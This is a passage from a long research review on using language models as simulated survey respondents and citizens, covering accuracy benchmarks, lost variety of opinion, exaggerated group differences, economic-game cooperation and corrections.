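Li and colleagues recorded the probability that GPT-4 assigned to each option. Most researchers ask for a single answer and repeat the question for many personas. In the Singapore study *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling*, GPT-5.4 received 14 facts about each of 2,012 real people and answered 30 times for each. Asking all the questions in one prompt cost about 300 dollars, half as much as asking them separately, and both methods gave results about equally close to the real ones.

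The amount of detail in the persona can change the result. When the prompts gave only a person's sex, GPT-4's answers favoured the view that abortion should always be a personal choice. When the prompts added race, education and religion, the answers favoured allowing abortion only after rape or incest or to save the woman's life. In a real survey, dividing the respondents into finer subgroups can't change the national figure, because the subgroups add up to the same total.

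### A hopeful start

The method became widely known through a 2023 paper by Lisa Argyle and colleagues, who gave GPT-3 descriptions of people from the same election survey. *Tastes without distinction* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the simulated respondents gave Mitt Romney 39.1 percent of the 2012 vote, compared with 40.4 percent among the real ones. According to *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?*, a report by the survey company Verasight, the simulated votes matched the real respondents' individual votes about 90 percent of the time. However, the descriptions included party and ideology, which make a vote easy to predict, and GPT-3 could have learned the results of past elections in training.

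In 2024, James Bisbee and colleagues repeated the exercise with ChatGPT and were much more sceptical. Every simulated average was within one standard deviation of the real one, but that is a lenient test, since if people's answers on a ten-point scale have a standard deviation of 3, the simulated average could be 3 points off and still pass. The simulated answers varied far less than people's, and the links between people's characteristics and their opinions often differed from those in the real data. The same prompt also gave different results over a three-month period.

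Later that year, Joon Sung Park and colleagues replaced the short profile with a two-hour interview for each of about 1,000 people. The simulated respondents reached 85 percent "normalised" accuracy on the General Social Survey, a survey of American attitudes, as Ku, Liu and colleagues (2026) report in *Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer*. Normalised accuracy is the model's accuracy divided by the rate at which people repeat their own answers when they retake the survey, so the model matched fewer than 85 percent of the answers. For example, if people repeat 80 percent of their answers and the model matches 68 percent, the normalised accuracy is 68 / 80 = 85 percent. The adjustment is reasonable because nobody can reliably predict an answer that the person would change.

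Any accuracy figure also needs a comparison with a simpler method. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) compares four models with a lookup table that returns the most common answer among real people with the same demographics. On American attitudes, the models predicted 50 to 59 percent of individual answers when asked for a single answer, and the table predicted 59 percent. On values in 63 countries, the models predicted 17 to 25 percent and the table 39 percent.

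These prompts contained only demographics, so the result isn't evidence against simulations based on long interviews. A person's other opinions are much more informative than demographics. On a Taiwanese election survey, Ku and colleagues found that a statistical model using demographics alone correctly predicted 47.0 percent of answers, barely more than always guessing the most common one (46.6 percent). A different statistical model that also used 28 of the person's other answers predicted 58.3 percent. Language models given the same answers, but not trained on this survey, predicted 48 to 52 percent.

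### A correct average and a divided public

The Singapore study used questions about how justifiable various things are, rated from 1 (never) to 10 (always). The table shows some of its results for the cheaper, single-prompt method.

| | Real average | Simulated average | Spread ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Euthanasia | 4.06 | 4.10 | 0.11 |
| Homosexuality | 3.38 | 4.20 | 0.43 |
| Death penalty | 4.70 | 5.33 | 0.05 |
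| Divorce | 4.14 | 6.24 | 0.17 |
| Benefit fraud | 2.51 | 1.00 | 0 |

For euthanasia, the simulated average is almost the same as the real one, but the standard deviation is 1.05 among simulated respondents and 3.17 among real ones. The real average and spread are close to what would result if 45 percent of people answered 1, 32 percent answered 5 and 23 percent answered 9. The simulated figures are closer to what would result if half answered 3 and half answered 5. A government that relied on the simulation would expect mild, general unease about a law on euthanasia, and could be surprised by a large group that rejects it completely and another that strongly supports it.

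Simulated answers varied less than real ones on all 27 questions, though answers about homosexuality retained the most variety. The researchers suggest that the model's answers reflect how controversial the subject is in Singapore, but they did not test this.

Li and colleagues offer an explanation for such losses. If 60 percent of a group hold one view and the rest hold another, a model that always gives the majority view is right 60 percent of the time, while a model that gives it 60 percent of the time is right 52 percent of the time (0.6² + 0.4²). Rewarding correct guesses therefore makes a model less likely to reproduce minority views.

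The argument doesn't fit the first stage of training, in which a model does best by giving each possible next word its true probability. It fits later training better, where developers often reward a single correct answer. It also shows why individual accuracy is a poor test of a silicon sample. On a question about unauthorised immigrants, a sample that exactly reproduced each group's spread of opinions would match individual respondents 45 percent of the time. GPT-4 scored higher, at 55 percent, because its simulated respondents disagreed with each other too little. Always choosing each group's most common answer would score 59 percent.

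### Caricatured groups

Giving the most common answer can also exaggerate the differences between groups. Suppose 60 percent of one group and 40 percent of another, equally large group support a policy. If all simulated people give their group's most common answer, support becomes 100 percent in the first group and 0 in the second. The overall average is still 50 percent and the spread ratio is still 1, so checking only the whole sample would not reveal the problem. But group membership now explains all of the variance, compared with 4 percent among real people. If real support were 60 and 80 percent, the same rule would give 100 percent in both groups and hide the difference.

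Chen and colleagues found that simulated respondents exaggerated the role of demographics in nearly all the combinations of question and group they tested. Political views explain about 1.5 percent of the variation in Americans' confidence in banks, but up to 67 percent among simulated respondents. Larger models were no better. Asking for the probability of each answer, instead of a single answer, brought the overall results much closer to the real ones, but the simulated respondents still exaggerated the role of demographics.

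Such errors can affect business decisions. Chen and colleagues estimate that a company using a silicon sample to find out which group most favours a product or idea would get the wrong group in 50 to 72 percent of cases. On the international questions, as many as 41 percent of cases showed a large simulated split between groups where real people hardly differed.

Ma and colleagues found similar caricatures in musical taste. They had three models from 2025 play 9,249 Americans who had taken part in a 2012 survey about the arts. Real women were 11 percentage points more likely than men to enjoy Broadway musicals, after adjusting for age, income and other characteristics, but the simulated difference was about 56 points. Real women were also 5 points more likely to enjoy country music, a less stereotypical difference that almost disappeared in the simulation.

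### Respondents unlike any real person

A silicon sample can also match the public's overall answers to every question but misrepresent how individuals combine those answers. For example, if half the public supports lower taxes and half supports higher spending, a sample could match both figures whether the same people hold both views or two opposing camps hold one each.

To test for this, Kumagae and Kaneko (2026, *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents*) treated each person's answers to 100 questions as a single profile. They matched each real respondent with the most similar simulated one and measured the average difference between their answers. They took the 95th percentile of these distances to measure how poorly the sample represents the people it fits worst. They then divided this by the same figure for distances between real people, so a score of 1 means the simulated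 sample does as well as another human sample would.

| Source of the respondents | World Values Survey (US) | American National Election Studies |
|---|---|---|
| Another human sample | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Statistical model that links pairs of answers | 1.04 | 1.09 |
| Real answers to each question, shuffled between people | 1.16 | 1.25 |
| Six language models | 1.20 to 1.28 | 1.28 to 1.37 |
| The same models, after correction | 1.13 to 1.15 | 1.18 to 1.23 |

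The correction adjusted the simulated answers so that the overall results for each question matched the real ones. It helped, but a clear gap remained. The two statistical methods had an unfair advantage over the language models because the researchers fitted and scored them on the same people. The comparison with another human sample doesn't have this problem.

Generating more respondents is not a practical solution. With 10,000 simulated respondents for every 100 real people, three of the models still scored between 1.09 and 1.13 on the World Values Survey. If the trend continued, they would need at least 500,000 to reach 1. Every model improved when shown all of a respondent's earlier answers instead of at most three, but none matched the statistical model that links pairs of answers.

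On the election survey, Llama 3.3 70B and two of Google's models produced simulated respondents close to typical real ones and left out the unusual ones. The other three models, including GPT-5.4 nano, also produced combinations of answers unlike those of any real respondent. Either kind of sample would be a poor basis for studying voters with mixed views.

### A tilt towards some groups

Evidence is mixed on whether language models consistently reflect mainly the views of educated, affluent and liberal people. Researchers often suspect that they do, since such people write much of the text that models learn from.

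Ma and colleagues found that, over all 17 kinds of music, the models predicted tastes slightly less accurately for people who were richer, better educated or white. This is the opposite of what we would expect if the models knew little about minorities and poorer people. On popular genres, however, the models were more accurate for white people than for other people, and on the remaining genres they were less accurate.

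The errors also vary in political direction. The poll aggregator 50+1 (2026) cites a study from February 2026 in which every model overestimated how favourably Americans viewed Kamala Harris. But when Verasight used GPT-6 Sol to forecast 14 Senate races in November 2026, the results were on average 5.7 points too Republican. Polling averages from the same day were 3.8 points too Republican, so the simulation shared much of its error with ordinary polls.

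Verasight's test is valuable because the model couldn't have learned the results in training. The company created 1,000 simulated voters per state and fixed its forecasts five weeks before the election. The forecasts' error on the winning margin was 8.3 points, compared with 6.4 for the polling averages, on a measure that gives large errors extra weight. The forecasts had the correct winner in nine of the 14 races, and the polls had the correct winner in ten. Fourteen races are too few to show that polls are reliably better, and Verasight has an interest in the result because it sells surveys of real people, but the test gives no reason to replace polls with simulations.

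The simulated voters also understated the differences between groups, whereas the simulated respondents in the study by Chen and colleagues exaggerated them. One possible reason is that voting already depends heavily on party and demographics, which leaves less room to exaggerate. The errors were largest for young people, independents and people who had not voted in 2024, whose choices are harder to predict from a profile.

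### Socially desirable answers

In surveys, the closest equivalent to idealization is socially desirable answering, in which people claim to behave or think in ways that others approve of. A sample isn't idealized just because its respondents disagree too little or their answers lean in one direction.

The Singapore study contains some evidence of this. On seven questions, about benefit fraud, theft, bribery, wife-beating, violence against others, terrorism and political violence, all the simulated respondents answered that the behaviour is never justifiable. Real respondents' averages ranged from 1.29 for terrorism to 2.51 for benefit fraud, which gives benefit fraud a level gap of −1.51. The simulated respondents condemned wrongdoing more even though most of the real ones spoke to an interviewer face to face, and so also had a reason to appear respectable.

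But real respondents' most common answer to these questions was probably also "never". If so, a model that always gives the most common answer would produce the same result without favouring respectable answers.

The Taiwanese survey shows how hard it is to separate the two explanations. One question asked whether it would be good to have a strong leader who can ignore parliament and elections. The language models' answers had a spread ratio of only 0.10 to 0.21, which could mean the models avoided undemocratic views. But an ordinary statistical model trained on the survey had an even lower ratio, about 0.04, although it had no training in what sounds respectable.

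Simulated respondents in Singapore were also more accepting of divorce, homosexuality and casual sex than real people were. Their answers might count as idealized by a liberal norm, but they are not obviously the ones a Singaporean would give to impress an interviewer. A simulated sample that overrepresents liberal people would explain them equally well.

On immigration, nearly all the simulated respondents agreed that immigrants fill important jobs, averaging 2.00 on a scale from 0 to 2, compared with 1.24 for real people. They also agreed more than real people did with the other three favourable statements. On the four unfavourable ones, such as that immigration increases crime, the averages from the single-prompt method were within 0.22 points of the real ones. A favourable view of immigration combined with a tendency to agree could explain both results, because the two would each raise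 agreement with favourable statements but largely cancel out on unfavourable ones.

In the music study, GPT-4.1's simulated respondents also liked too many genres, enjoying almost 8 of the 17 on average, while real respondents enjoyed about 4. Folk music appealed to 19 percent of real respondents and 82 percent of simulated ones. But the simulated respondents liked opera less than real people did and hip-hop about as much, so open-mindedness doesn't easily explain their broader tastes. It is hard to name a norm that would favour this combination.

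There is therefore good evidence that simulated respondents condemn wrongdoing more uniformly than people do, but only weak evidence that they favour socially desirable answers in general. A better test would use questions whose most common answer isn't the socially desirable one. Researchers could also vary whether the prompt describes an interviewer or an anonymous form, since people tend to admit more when they answer in private.

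### Models without refusals

Safety training might make simulated opinions more uniform by teaching models to avoid controversial answers. Ku and colleagues tested part of this explanation by comparing three models with their "abliterated" versions, which no longer refuse requests. Developers make these versions by finding and removing a pattern in the model's internal calculations that is linked to refusing.

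Each model received five demographic facts about a Taiwanese respondent, the person's answers to 28 questions, and the public's overall answers to 14 others. It then predicted the person's answers to those 14. The last two columns show the standard deviation of the predicted answers as a percentage of that of the real answers.

| Model | Correct, original (%) | Correct, abliterated (%) | Spread, original (%) | Spread, abliterated (%) |
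|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss 120B | 51.3 | 45.2 | 85 | 90 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 52.1 | 52.0 | 84 | 76 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 47.6 | 45.4 | 67 | 45 |

Removing refusals increased the spread only slightly in gpt-oss and made the other two models more uniform. If the training behind refusals were the main cause of lost disagreement, the spread should have increased in all three. The results are therefore fairly strong evidence against the simplest version of this explanation, at least for these models.

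This result doesn't rule out assistant training as a cause, because abliteration removes refusals but leaves most of the effects of training a model to be helpful and agreeable. Abliteration can also damage a model, which may be why gpt-oss became less accurate. The prompts also described how the public had answered, which gave the models a guide to the right amount of disagreement whether or not they could refuse. A broader test would compare base models with their post-trained versions, as Binz and colleagues did for psychological experiments.

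The original models also kept far more variety here than GPT-5.4 did in Singapore, so language models do not always lose disagreement to the same extent. The studies' designs differ in too many ways to identify the reason, but the extra information in the prompts probably helped.

### Synthetic results presented as polls

Companies already sell simulated respondents, which are appealing because only about 0.5 to 2 percent of Americans complete an interview when a pollster contacts them, according to Verasight's *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*. Simile, which is working with Gallup, raised $100 million in February 2026. In March, the survey company Qualtrics announced that clients could combine human and synthetic respondents on one platform.

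A dispute broke out the same month over a study of maternal health. The news site Axios reported that 88 percent of Americans saw maternal deaths as a serious problem, as if the figure came from an ordinary poll. It came from simulated people that the company Aaru created for the organisation Heartland Forward. Axios later added a note that Aaru is "an AI simulation research firm", as Tangermann reports in *Chat, Who's Gonna Win the Election?* The complaint was about labelling, so it would stand even if the figure were accurate.

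50+1 responded by excluding all such results from its polling averages, including those that mix real and simulated respondents. One of its reasons is that a poll asks people what they think, while a simulation predicts what they would say. Another is that adding simulated respondents shrinks the calculated margin of error without providing new information about the public. For a random sample of people, the usual margin falls from about 4.4 percentage points with 500 respondents to 0.4 with 50,000, but adding simulated respondents only measures the model's output more precisely.

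Averaging several simulations may not help either, because language models learn from much of the same text and may share the same errors. Different polling companies make partly different mistakes, which tend to cancel out. 50+1 also warns of a feedback loop if simulations learn from polls and polls start to include simulations. These are good reasons to keep simulations out of a polling average, but not to avoid them for every purpose.

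Pew Research Center doesn't simulate public opinion with AI, according to one of its vice presidents, Courtney Kennedy, quoted in *Pew Research warns AI-generated polling and fake respondents threaten survey accuracy* (2026). The American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR), the main professional body for American pollsters, allows such data but restricts how researchers may describe it. Its members amended AAPOR's *The Code of Professional Ethics and Practices* (2026) in June. Under the new rules:

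- only human beings count as participants or respondents;
- researchers should not use words such as "poll" or "survey" for data created by AI;
- they must explain how they generated any simulated responses and whether anyone checked them;
- if a sample mixes people and simulations, they must make this clear and give the number of human responses.

The code would have required a clear label on a study like Aaru's. It does not set a standard of accuracy, so a researcher can follow these rules and still publish a silicon sample that badly misrepresents the public. AAPOR's members pledge to follow the code, but it isn't law, so a company outside the association can ignore it.

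AAPOR had also published a task force report on AI in survey research in May. According to notes on Dominic Ricottone's wiki, the report distinguishes three uses of simulated respondents: testing a questionnaire before the real survey, filling in missing answers afterwards, and creating synthetic data. Testing a questionnaire is the safest, because even a simulated respondent with opinions unlike anyone's can reveal that a form sends people to the wrong question. Filling in missing answers is riskier, because a model that gives the most common answer each time would make the public look more united than it is.

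## Policy simulations: populations of simulated citizens

A policy simulation tries to predict what people would do if something changed, whereas a poll measures what they think now. In the simplest kind of simulation, each simulated citizen reads a message and then answers questions. The climate experiment that Li and Ji simulated included a message about how much scientists agree, another about changing social norms, and an exercise in which participants wrote a letter to future generations. A ministry could pay to spread whichever most increased support for climate policy.

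In more ambitious simulations, the citizens also react to one another, as in Hou and colleagues' study of vaccine hesitancy. A government that tested a voluntary scheme on such a population would learn whether people keep cooperating or the scheme needs penalties.

Few policies have both a simulated outcome and a real one to compare it with. Economic games are a useful substitute because researchers have watched people play them for decades.

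### Giving in the public goods game

In a common version of the public goods game, four players each receive 20 points per round and decide how many to put into a shared pool. Every player then gets back 0.4 points for each point in the pool, whoever gave it. A player who gives a point therefore loses 0.6 points, while the other three gain 1.2 points in total.

If all four give everything, the pool holds 80 points and each player ends the round with 32. If one player keeps everything while the others give everything, the pool holds 60 points. The three givers end with 24 each, and the free-rider ends with 44, the same 24 plus the 20 they kept. If nobody gives, everyone stays at 20. Saving water in a drought and paying taxes honestly pose a similar problem.

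People typically give 40 to 60 percent of their points in early rounds and less later, according to reviews cited in *Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows* (2026). The usual explanation is that many people are conditional cooperators, who give if others give but cut back when they see free-riding.

*Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (Bin Tareaf, 2026) tested whether simulated groups behave the same way. In its benchmark, SILICA, twelve open-weight models played five games over 9,115 runs. Each group consisted of copies of a single model, and the public goods game lasted ten rounds. The last column of the table comes from a repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose whether to cooperate. Each player gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if neither does. If only one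 cooperates, that player gets 0 and the other gets 5.

| Players | Given in round 1 (%) | Given in round 10 (%) | Cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 50 | 15 | 20 to 50 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 55 | 97 | 94 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 50 | 99 | 100 |
| Qwen3 14B | 50 | 50 | 85 |
| Qwen3 4B | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Qwen3 32B | 15 | 0 | 95 |

Eleven models completed the public goods game. In the first round, eight gave within 10 percentage points of what people gave, a margin Bin Tareaf had set in advance, but none did in the last round. Seven models gave more in the last round than in the first, three gave the same, and only Qwen3 32B gave less. Average giving across the 11 models rose from 57 to 74 percent, while people's giving falls from 50 to 15 percent. If we treat ten rounds of experience as the change in circumstances, the effect gap is about +53 points.

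The match in the first round is also not very impressive. Half is an obvious choice for a model with no reason to give another amount, and Qwen3 14B's groups gave half in almost every run, whereas a human average near half combines people who give everything with people who give little or nothing.

Simple programs can simulate a decline in giving, though not all do. Bin Tareaf also ran one that follows a rule of conditional cooperation, and its giving fell from 48 to 7 percent. Giving would fall by that much if everyone gave about four-fifths of the previous round's average. Another program, which learns by trial and error, lowered its giving by only 3 points, although it cooperated about as often as people do in the prisoner's dilemma.

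### A policy that seems to need no enforcement

Suppose a government tests a voluntary scheme with the same payoffs on citizens simulated by Llama 3.1 8B. After ten rounds, the simulated citizens give 97 percent of their points, and each ends the round with 31.6 of a possible 32 points. Enforcement could add at most 0.4 points per person, so the government would see little reason to pay for it. Real people who give 15 percent end the round with 21.8 points, and perfect enforcement could add 10.2 points each.

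A government that simulated the enforcement itself might conclude that penalties are harmful as well as unnecessary. In one version of SILICA's game, players could give up points after each round to take points away from others, removing 3 for every 1 they gave up. This option raises giving in human groups. In the simulated groups, it lowered final giving in four of the nine models that allowed a comparison, by as much as 53 percentage points. The models that used the most points on punishment also reduced their giving the most.

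Part of this result is unavoidable, because a group that already gives 99 percent cannot give much more, but that limit doesn't explain why giving fell. The human result for punishment comes from a single experiment, and fines between players differ from fines set by a state.

#### Why giving does not decline

One possible reason is that every player in a group was a copy of the same model. If all the copies start by giving half or more, none of them meets a free-rider. *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025) provides some evidence for this. In the study, GPT-4o and o1, a reasoning model from the same company, played ten rounds of a similar game in groups of four. Groups of only GPT-4o kept cooperating at a very high rate. In groups with two copies of each model, cooperation started at 57.5 percent and fell below 50 percent, because GPT-4o cooperated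 less and less as it played with the more selfish o1.

If this explanation is right, the loss of variety seen in silicon samples can change what happens in a simulated society, even if the society's average behaviour is accurate at the start. But the explanation is incomplete, because it does not account for the seven models whose giving rose.

Na, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Behavioral Profiles for Language Model Simulation of Out-of-Distribution Human Behavior*, found more direct evidence that simulations are missing people's reaction to free-riding. They compared simulations with 250 real public goods games on a scale where 0 means no better than an uninformed guess and 100 means as close to the real results as another group of people would be. Simulated players without a personal profile scored −1.0. The score rose to 65.5 when each profile described how sharply a real participant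 had cut contributions after others behaved badly. In the researchers' example, a participant who cuts back sharply gives 20, 20 and 18 points, then 4 after two others give nothing.

SILICA's results apply to small models that run on a single consumer graphics card, and Bin Tareaf warns that they do not show how leading models behave. The human figures mostly come from university students in Europe, North America and Israel, so a model that does not match them may still resemble other groups of people.

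### Are simulated citizens generally too generous?

Several studies suggest that simulated citizens are more cooperative than real people. Teo lists comparisons in which early GPT models divided money more fairly than people and, on average, cooperated more in repeated games. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025) found in *Rationality Check! Benchmarking the Rationality of Large Language Models* that simulated societies were more cooperative and more uniform than human ones.

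*Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026) compared models with people across 100 rounds and also found that the models generally cooperated more. But people cooperated more when they kept the same partner throughout than when they changed partners, while the models cooperated slightly less. A city that used such a simulation to decide whether to keep neighbours together when it rebuilds an estate could get the direction of the effect wrong. The study reports no statistical tests, so the small decline among the models may be due to chance.

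#### Reasoning models

Other results are evidence against a general bias towards generosity. Li and Shirado compared four pairs of models from 2024 and 2025, with and without reasoning, in three games. Each model played each game 100 times. In the dictator game, one player decides how much of a sum to give to another. In the other two, players choose whether to cooperate.

| Model | Given in the dictator game (%) | Cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma (%) | Cooperation in the public goods game (%) |
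|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 50 | 95 | 96 |
| o1 (reasoning) | 42 | 16 | 20 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 47 | 96 | 100 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking (reasoning) | 30 | 3 | 2 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 49 | 3 | 23 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 28 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 41 | 100 | 99 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, extended thinking | 32 | 96 | 93 |

In the meta-analysis that SILICA uses, people give away an average of 28 percent of the money in the dictator game. All four models without reasoning gave far more, and the reasoning models came closer to people. But in the prisoner's dilemma, three of the reasoning models cooperated less than people usually do. A government would conclude that a voluntary scheme is enough if GPT-4o played its simulated citizens, and that no voluntary scheme can work if DeepSeek-R1 did.

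Both kinds of citizen are idealized, GPT-4o's by a norm of generosity and DeepSeek-R1's by one of strict self-interest.

Reasoning can also change the behaviour of a single model. GPT-4o cooperated in 96 percent of public goods games when it answered at once, but in only 33 percent when it worked through 15 steps first. GPT-4o wrote the steps itself, and in one example the last step was to consider uncertainty and "ensure self-interest". The decline may come partly from the content of the steps rather than from the longer reasoning.

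Reasoning is not the only influence on cooperation, since DeepSeek-V3 rarely cooperated when it didn't use reasoning and Claude 3.7 Sonnet nearly always cooperated when it did. Newer models don't follow a single trend either. Affonso found opposite results for OpenAI's and Google's models.

#### The same model in different games

Qwen3 4B gave everything in SILICA's public goods game but never cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma, and Qwen3 32B did almost the opposite. A generous person would probably be generous in more than one game, so it is hard to call either model generous or selfish in general.

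Cooperation can also depend on details that should not matter. When Bin Tareaf swapped the order in which the prompt listed the two actions, keeping the words and payoffs the same, Qwen3 14B's cooperation fell by 58 percentage points and Llama 3.1 8B's by 40. But presenting the same information in another form made a significant difference in only 8 of 71 comparisons. Changes to the content, such as a more selfish persona or an instruction to reason step by step, made a significant difference in 56 of 111.

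A model's compliance can also look like generosity. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide 100 points and the other accepts or refuses. Normally both players get nothing if the offer is refused, but in one of SILICA's variants the player who refused received 40 points. Qwen3 8B accepted every offer in both versions, including 10 points when refusing would have earned it 40. Only one of the 12 models, a small reasoning model, consistently refused offers below 40 and accepted the rest.

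This failure may matter more for policy than the level of generosity. Taxes, subsidies and fines work by changing what people gain from a choice, and most of these simulated citizens did not respond correctly when that gain changed.

### Predicting the effect of a message

Responses to a message are easier to simulate than a society, because each citizen can respond alone. The most encouraging evidence is the *Nature* study by Ashokkumar and colleagues, in which GPT-4 predicted 469 experimental effects about as accurately as the pooled forecasts of people. An earlier version, *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models* by Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, reported a correlation of 0.85 between predicted and real effects on a slightly different set of data.

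GPT-4 could not have memorized all the answers, because the correlation remained high for studies that nobody had published or posted when its training data ended. Bickley notes that combining GPT-4's predictions with human forecasts worked better than using either alone.

The correlations were lower for 15 megastudies, large experiments that compare many ways of achieving the same goal, though still comparable to those of pooled expert forecasts. Megastudies are closer to the questions policymakers face. A health agency with ten messages about the same vaccine, for example, has to compare them with each other, which is harder than telling strong effects from weak ones across dozens of unrelated experiments.

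*LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method* (2025) adds that correlations were low for field experiments, which take place outside a survey, and for differences in effect between demographic groups. *The AI interviewer* cites a repeat of 154 psychology experiments in which GPT-4 reproduced 76 percent of the main effects but only 47 percent of the interactions, where one factor changes the effect of another. Simulations may therefore be better at finding a message that works on average than at identifying who it works for.

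Accuracy may also vary by topic. *Simulating Public Opinion* describes a study in which GPT-4 chose the right outcome for about 78 percent of published field experiments, but did worse on those involving gender or countries outside the West.

#### From beliefs to actions

The main evidence against trusting such predictions comes from Li and Ji, whose three small models predicted individual answers well but effects badly. The regressions they compared with the models had an advantage, since they were fitted to real participants' answers. But that advantage doesn't affect their second finding, that across countries the accuracy of the simulated answers was almost unrelated to the accuracy of the predicted effects (a correlation of 0.10). So even if a simulation reproduces citizens' current opinions, a government can't conclude that it will predict their response to a message.

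The largest errors concerned behaviour. Besides asking about beliefs and policies, the experiment gave participants a task that let them have up to eight trees planted. Among real people, the correlation between believing in climate change and doing the task was 0.11. Among people simulated by GPT-4o mini, it was 0.39, and it rose to 0.75 when the prompt told the model to reason from a person's values and beliefs to their actions.

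With that prompt, messages that changed simulated beliefs more also tended to increase simulated tree planting more (a correlation of 0.82). Among real people, the two effects were unrelated (−0.03). A ministry using this simulation would choose the message that changed beliefs most and expect it to get the most trees planted. The simulated citizens are idealized in that they consistently act on what they believe.

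This consistency explains only part of the error. The same prompt produced the most accurate estimates of the effects overall, with errors of 5.4 to 5.8 percentage points instead of 8.7 to 9.4. Telling the model that behaviour changes less than attitudes improved its predictions of tree planting for one message, made almost no difference for a second and worsened them for a third.

Showing the models answers from similar real people was much more damaging. It made individual answers more accurate, but for Claude 3 Haiku it raised the error in the predicted effect on tree planting from 8.4 to 44.2 points on a 100-point scale. The larger error is equivalent to about three and a half of the eight trees.

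The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Ashokkumar and colleagues mainly tested whether GPT-4 could tell larger effects from smaller ones in American surveys, while Li and Ji measured how far smaller models' estimates were from the actual size of each effect, including effects on behaviour. Li and Ji recommend using simulations to screen ideas before testing them on people.

### When the message changes who is simulated

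A prediction can also go wrong because the message changes the simulated person. In a randomised trial, chance decides who sees which message, so the groups are similar and any later difference between them should come from the message. Lin, Yun and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Illusion of Intervention* that a simulation only appears to improve on this by letting the same persona read both messages.

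A persona prompt leaves most of a person unspecified, so the model infers the rest from everything in the prompt, including any message the simulated person is given to read. In one experiment, the persona gave only an age and a sex. Some simulated people read that many people want border security to be a top concern, while others read that immigrants contribute to the economy and fill essential jobs. All then rated the priority of reducing illegal immigration. In ordinary text, conservatives are more likely to encounter statements like the one about border security, so the model may play a more conservative person when the prompt includes it.

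Suppose that 80 percent of Republicans and 30 percent of Democrats call the issue a high priority, and that neither statement changes anyone's mind. If the model plays a Republican 60 percent of the time after the first statement, and a Democrat otherwise, 0.6 × 80 + 0.4 × 30 = 60 percent of its answers will be "high priority". If it plays a Republican 40 percent of the time after the second, the figure will be 50 percent, and the simulation will show an effect of 10 points when the true effect is zero.

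In general,

observed effect = true effect + selection bias

where selection bias is the average difference in answers that comes only from the change in who is simulated. It can be positive or negative, so it can exaggerate an effect or hide one. It is a possible reason why GPT-4's predicted effects were too large in the *Nature* study, but nobody seems to have tested this.

#### Detecting the change

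To detect the problem, Lin and colleagues asked about things that the message should not affect, such as the person's race or citizenship. They measured the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two populations in the share giving each answer. In the example above, the shares of Republicans and Democrats each differ by 20 points, so the distance is 0.5 × (0.2 + 0.2) = 0.2. Identical populations would score 0, apart from chance differences.

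They tested six models, mostly with 100 personas and 30 trials for each. In most models, the answers differed substantially between the two statements. Similar shifts occurred when simulated users talked to an assistant that praised or criticised a book or film, though the size of the shifts varied widely between models.

Some of these questions are better evidence than others. Reading a sentence about the border can't change a real person's race, but it might slightly change their stated ideology or their view of climate policy. In the book experiment, race and similar characteristics barely changed for some models, while answers about whether the person had heard of the book changed more. The study also had no human participants, so it shows that the comparison inside the simulation is flawed, but not how far the simulated result is from the real effect.

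Lin and colleagues suggest that better models may be more prone to the problem, because they are better at inferring the kind of person who would fit a conversation. The evidence is mixed. Two of the weaker models hardly shifted in the film experiment, but the smallest model shifted the most in the survey.

The obvious way to reduce the shift is to specify more about the person. Adding region, income, education and marital status made the shift larger at first in several models. Adding answers closely related to the subject, such as whether the person thinks the border is secure, usually reduced it. The estimated effects also changed as the researchers added the first details, then stabilized, which suggests the original estimates were partly wrong.

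However, more detail can make a simulation less realistic. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) points out that anything in a prompt becomes more prominent than it would be in real life. A simulated shopper whose prompt lists competitors' prices may weigh them more than a real shopper who would never have looked them up. A simulated citizen whose prompt lists ten opinions about immigration may react to a message about the border like someone preoccupied with the subject.

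*Passing Coarse Marginal Checks Can Be Cheap* (2026) notes that a simulation can forecast effects well overall and still get the make-up of its population wrong. A government that wants to know which citizens a policy would persuade cannot accept that error, though it may be acceptable to a government that cares only about the average response.

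## Repairs: more realistic simulated people and corrections from real ones

A researcher who knows that simulated people differ from real ones can try to make the simulated people more realistic, or leave them as they are and use a small number of real people to correct the result. A more realistic simulator has to behave like people even in situations that nobody has checked. Correction is less demanding because it can work with unrealistic answers, as long as they correlate with real ones.

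### Prompting for realism

The easiest repair is to tell the model how real people behave. Zhou and colleagues tried this on 50 customer-service tasks with GPT-5 mini as the customer. Drawing on the differences they had already measured, they instructed the model to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, express uncertainty, push back and show frustration after errors.

| | People | Ordinary prompt | Realism prompt |
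|---|---|---|---|
| Turns with polite words (%) | 11.0 | 44.0 | 28.0 |
| Customer's words that come in the first two turns (%) | 32 | 43 | 38 |
| Turns that express uncertainty (%) | 6 | 7 | 13 |
| Turns with a long dash (%) | 1.7 | 59 | 73 |
| Turns with emotional words (%) | 1.3 | 1.3 | 0.7 |
| Turns that switch approach (%) | 12 | 8 | 6 |

The prompt made the simulated customer less polite and slower to give information, but it also made the customer express too much uncertainty and use roughly half as many emotional words, though it was meant to increase them. The User-Sim Index fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

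Part of that fall comes from how the index treats rare behaviours. By its formula, the drop in emotional words from 1.3 to 0.7 percent of turns lowers the score for that behaviour from 100 to 70, while the much larger improvement in politeness raises its score only from 40 to 56. But the calibration error, which does not depend on counting words, also worsened, from 18 to 29 points. Zhou and colleagues consider this a small first experiment that does not rule out better prompts. The sales simulator that Chen told to be uninterested or impatient did come close to the right average level of interest.

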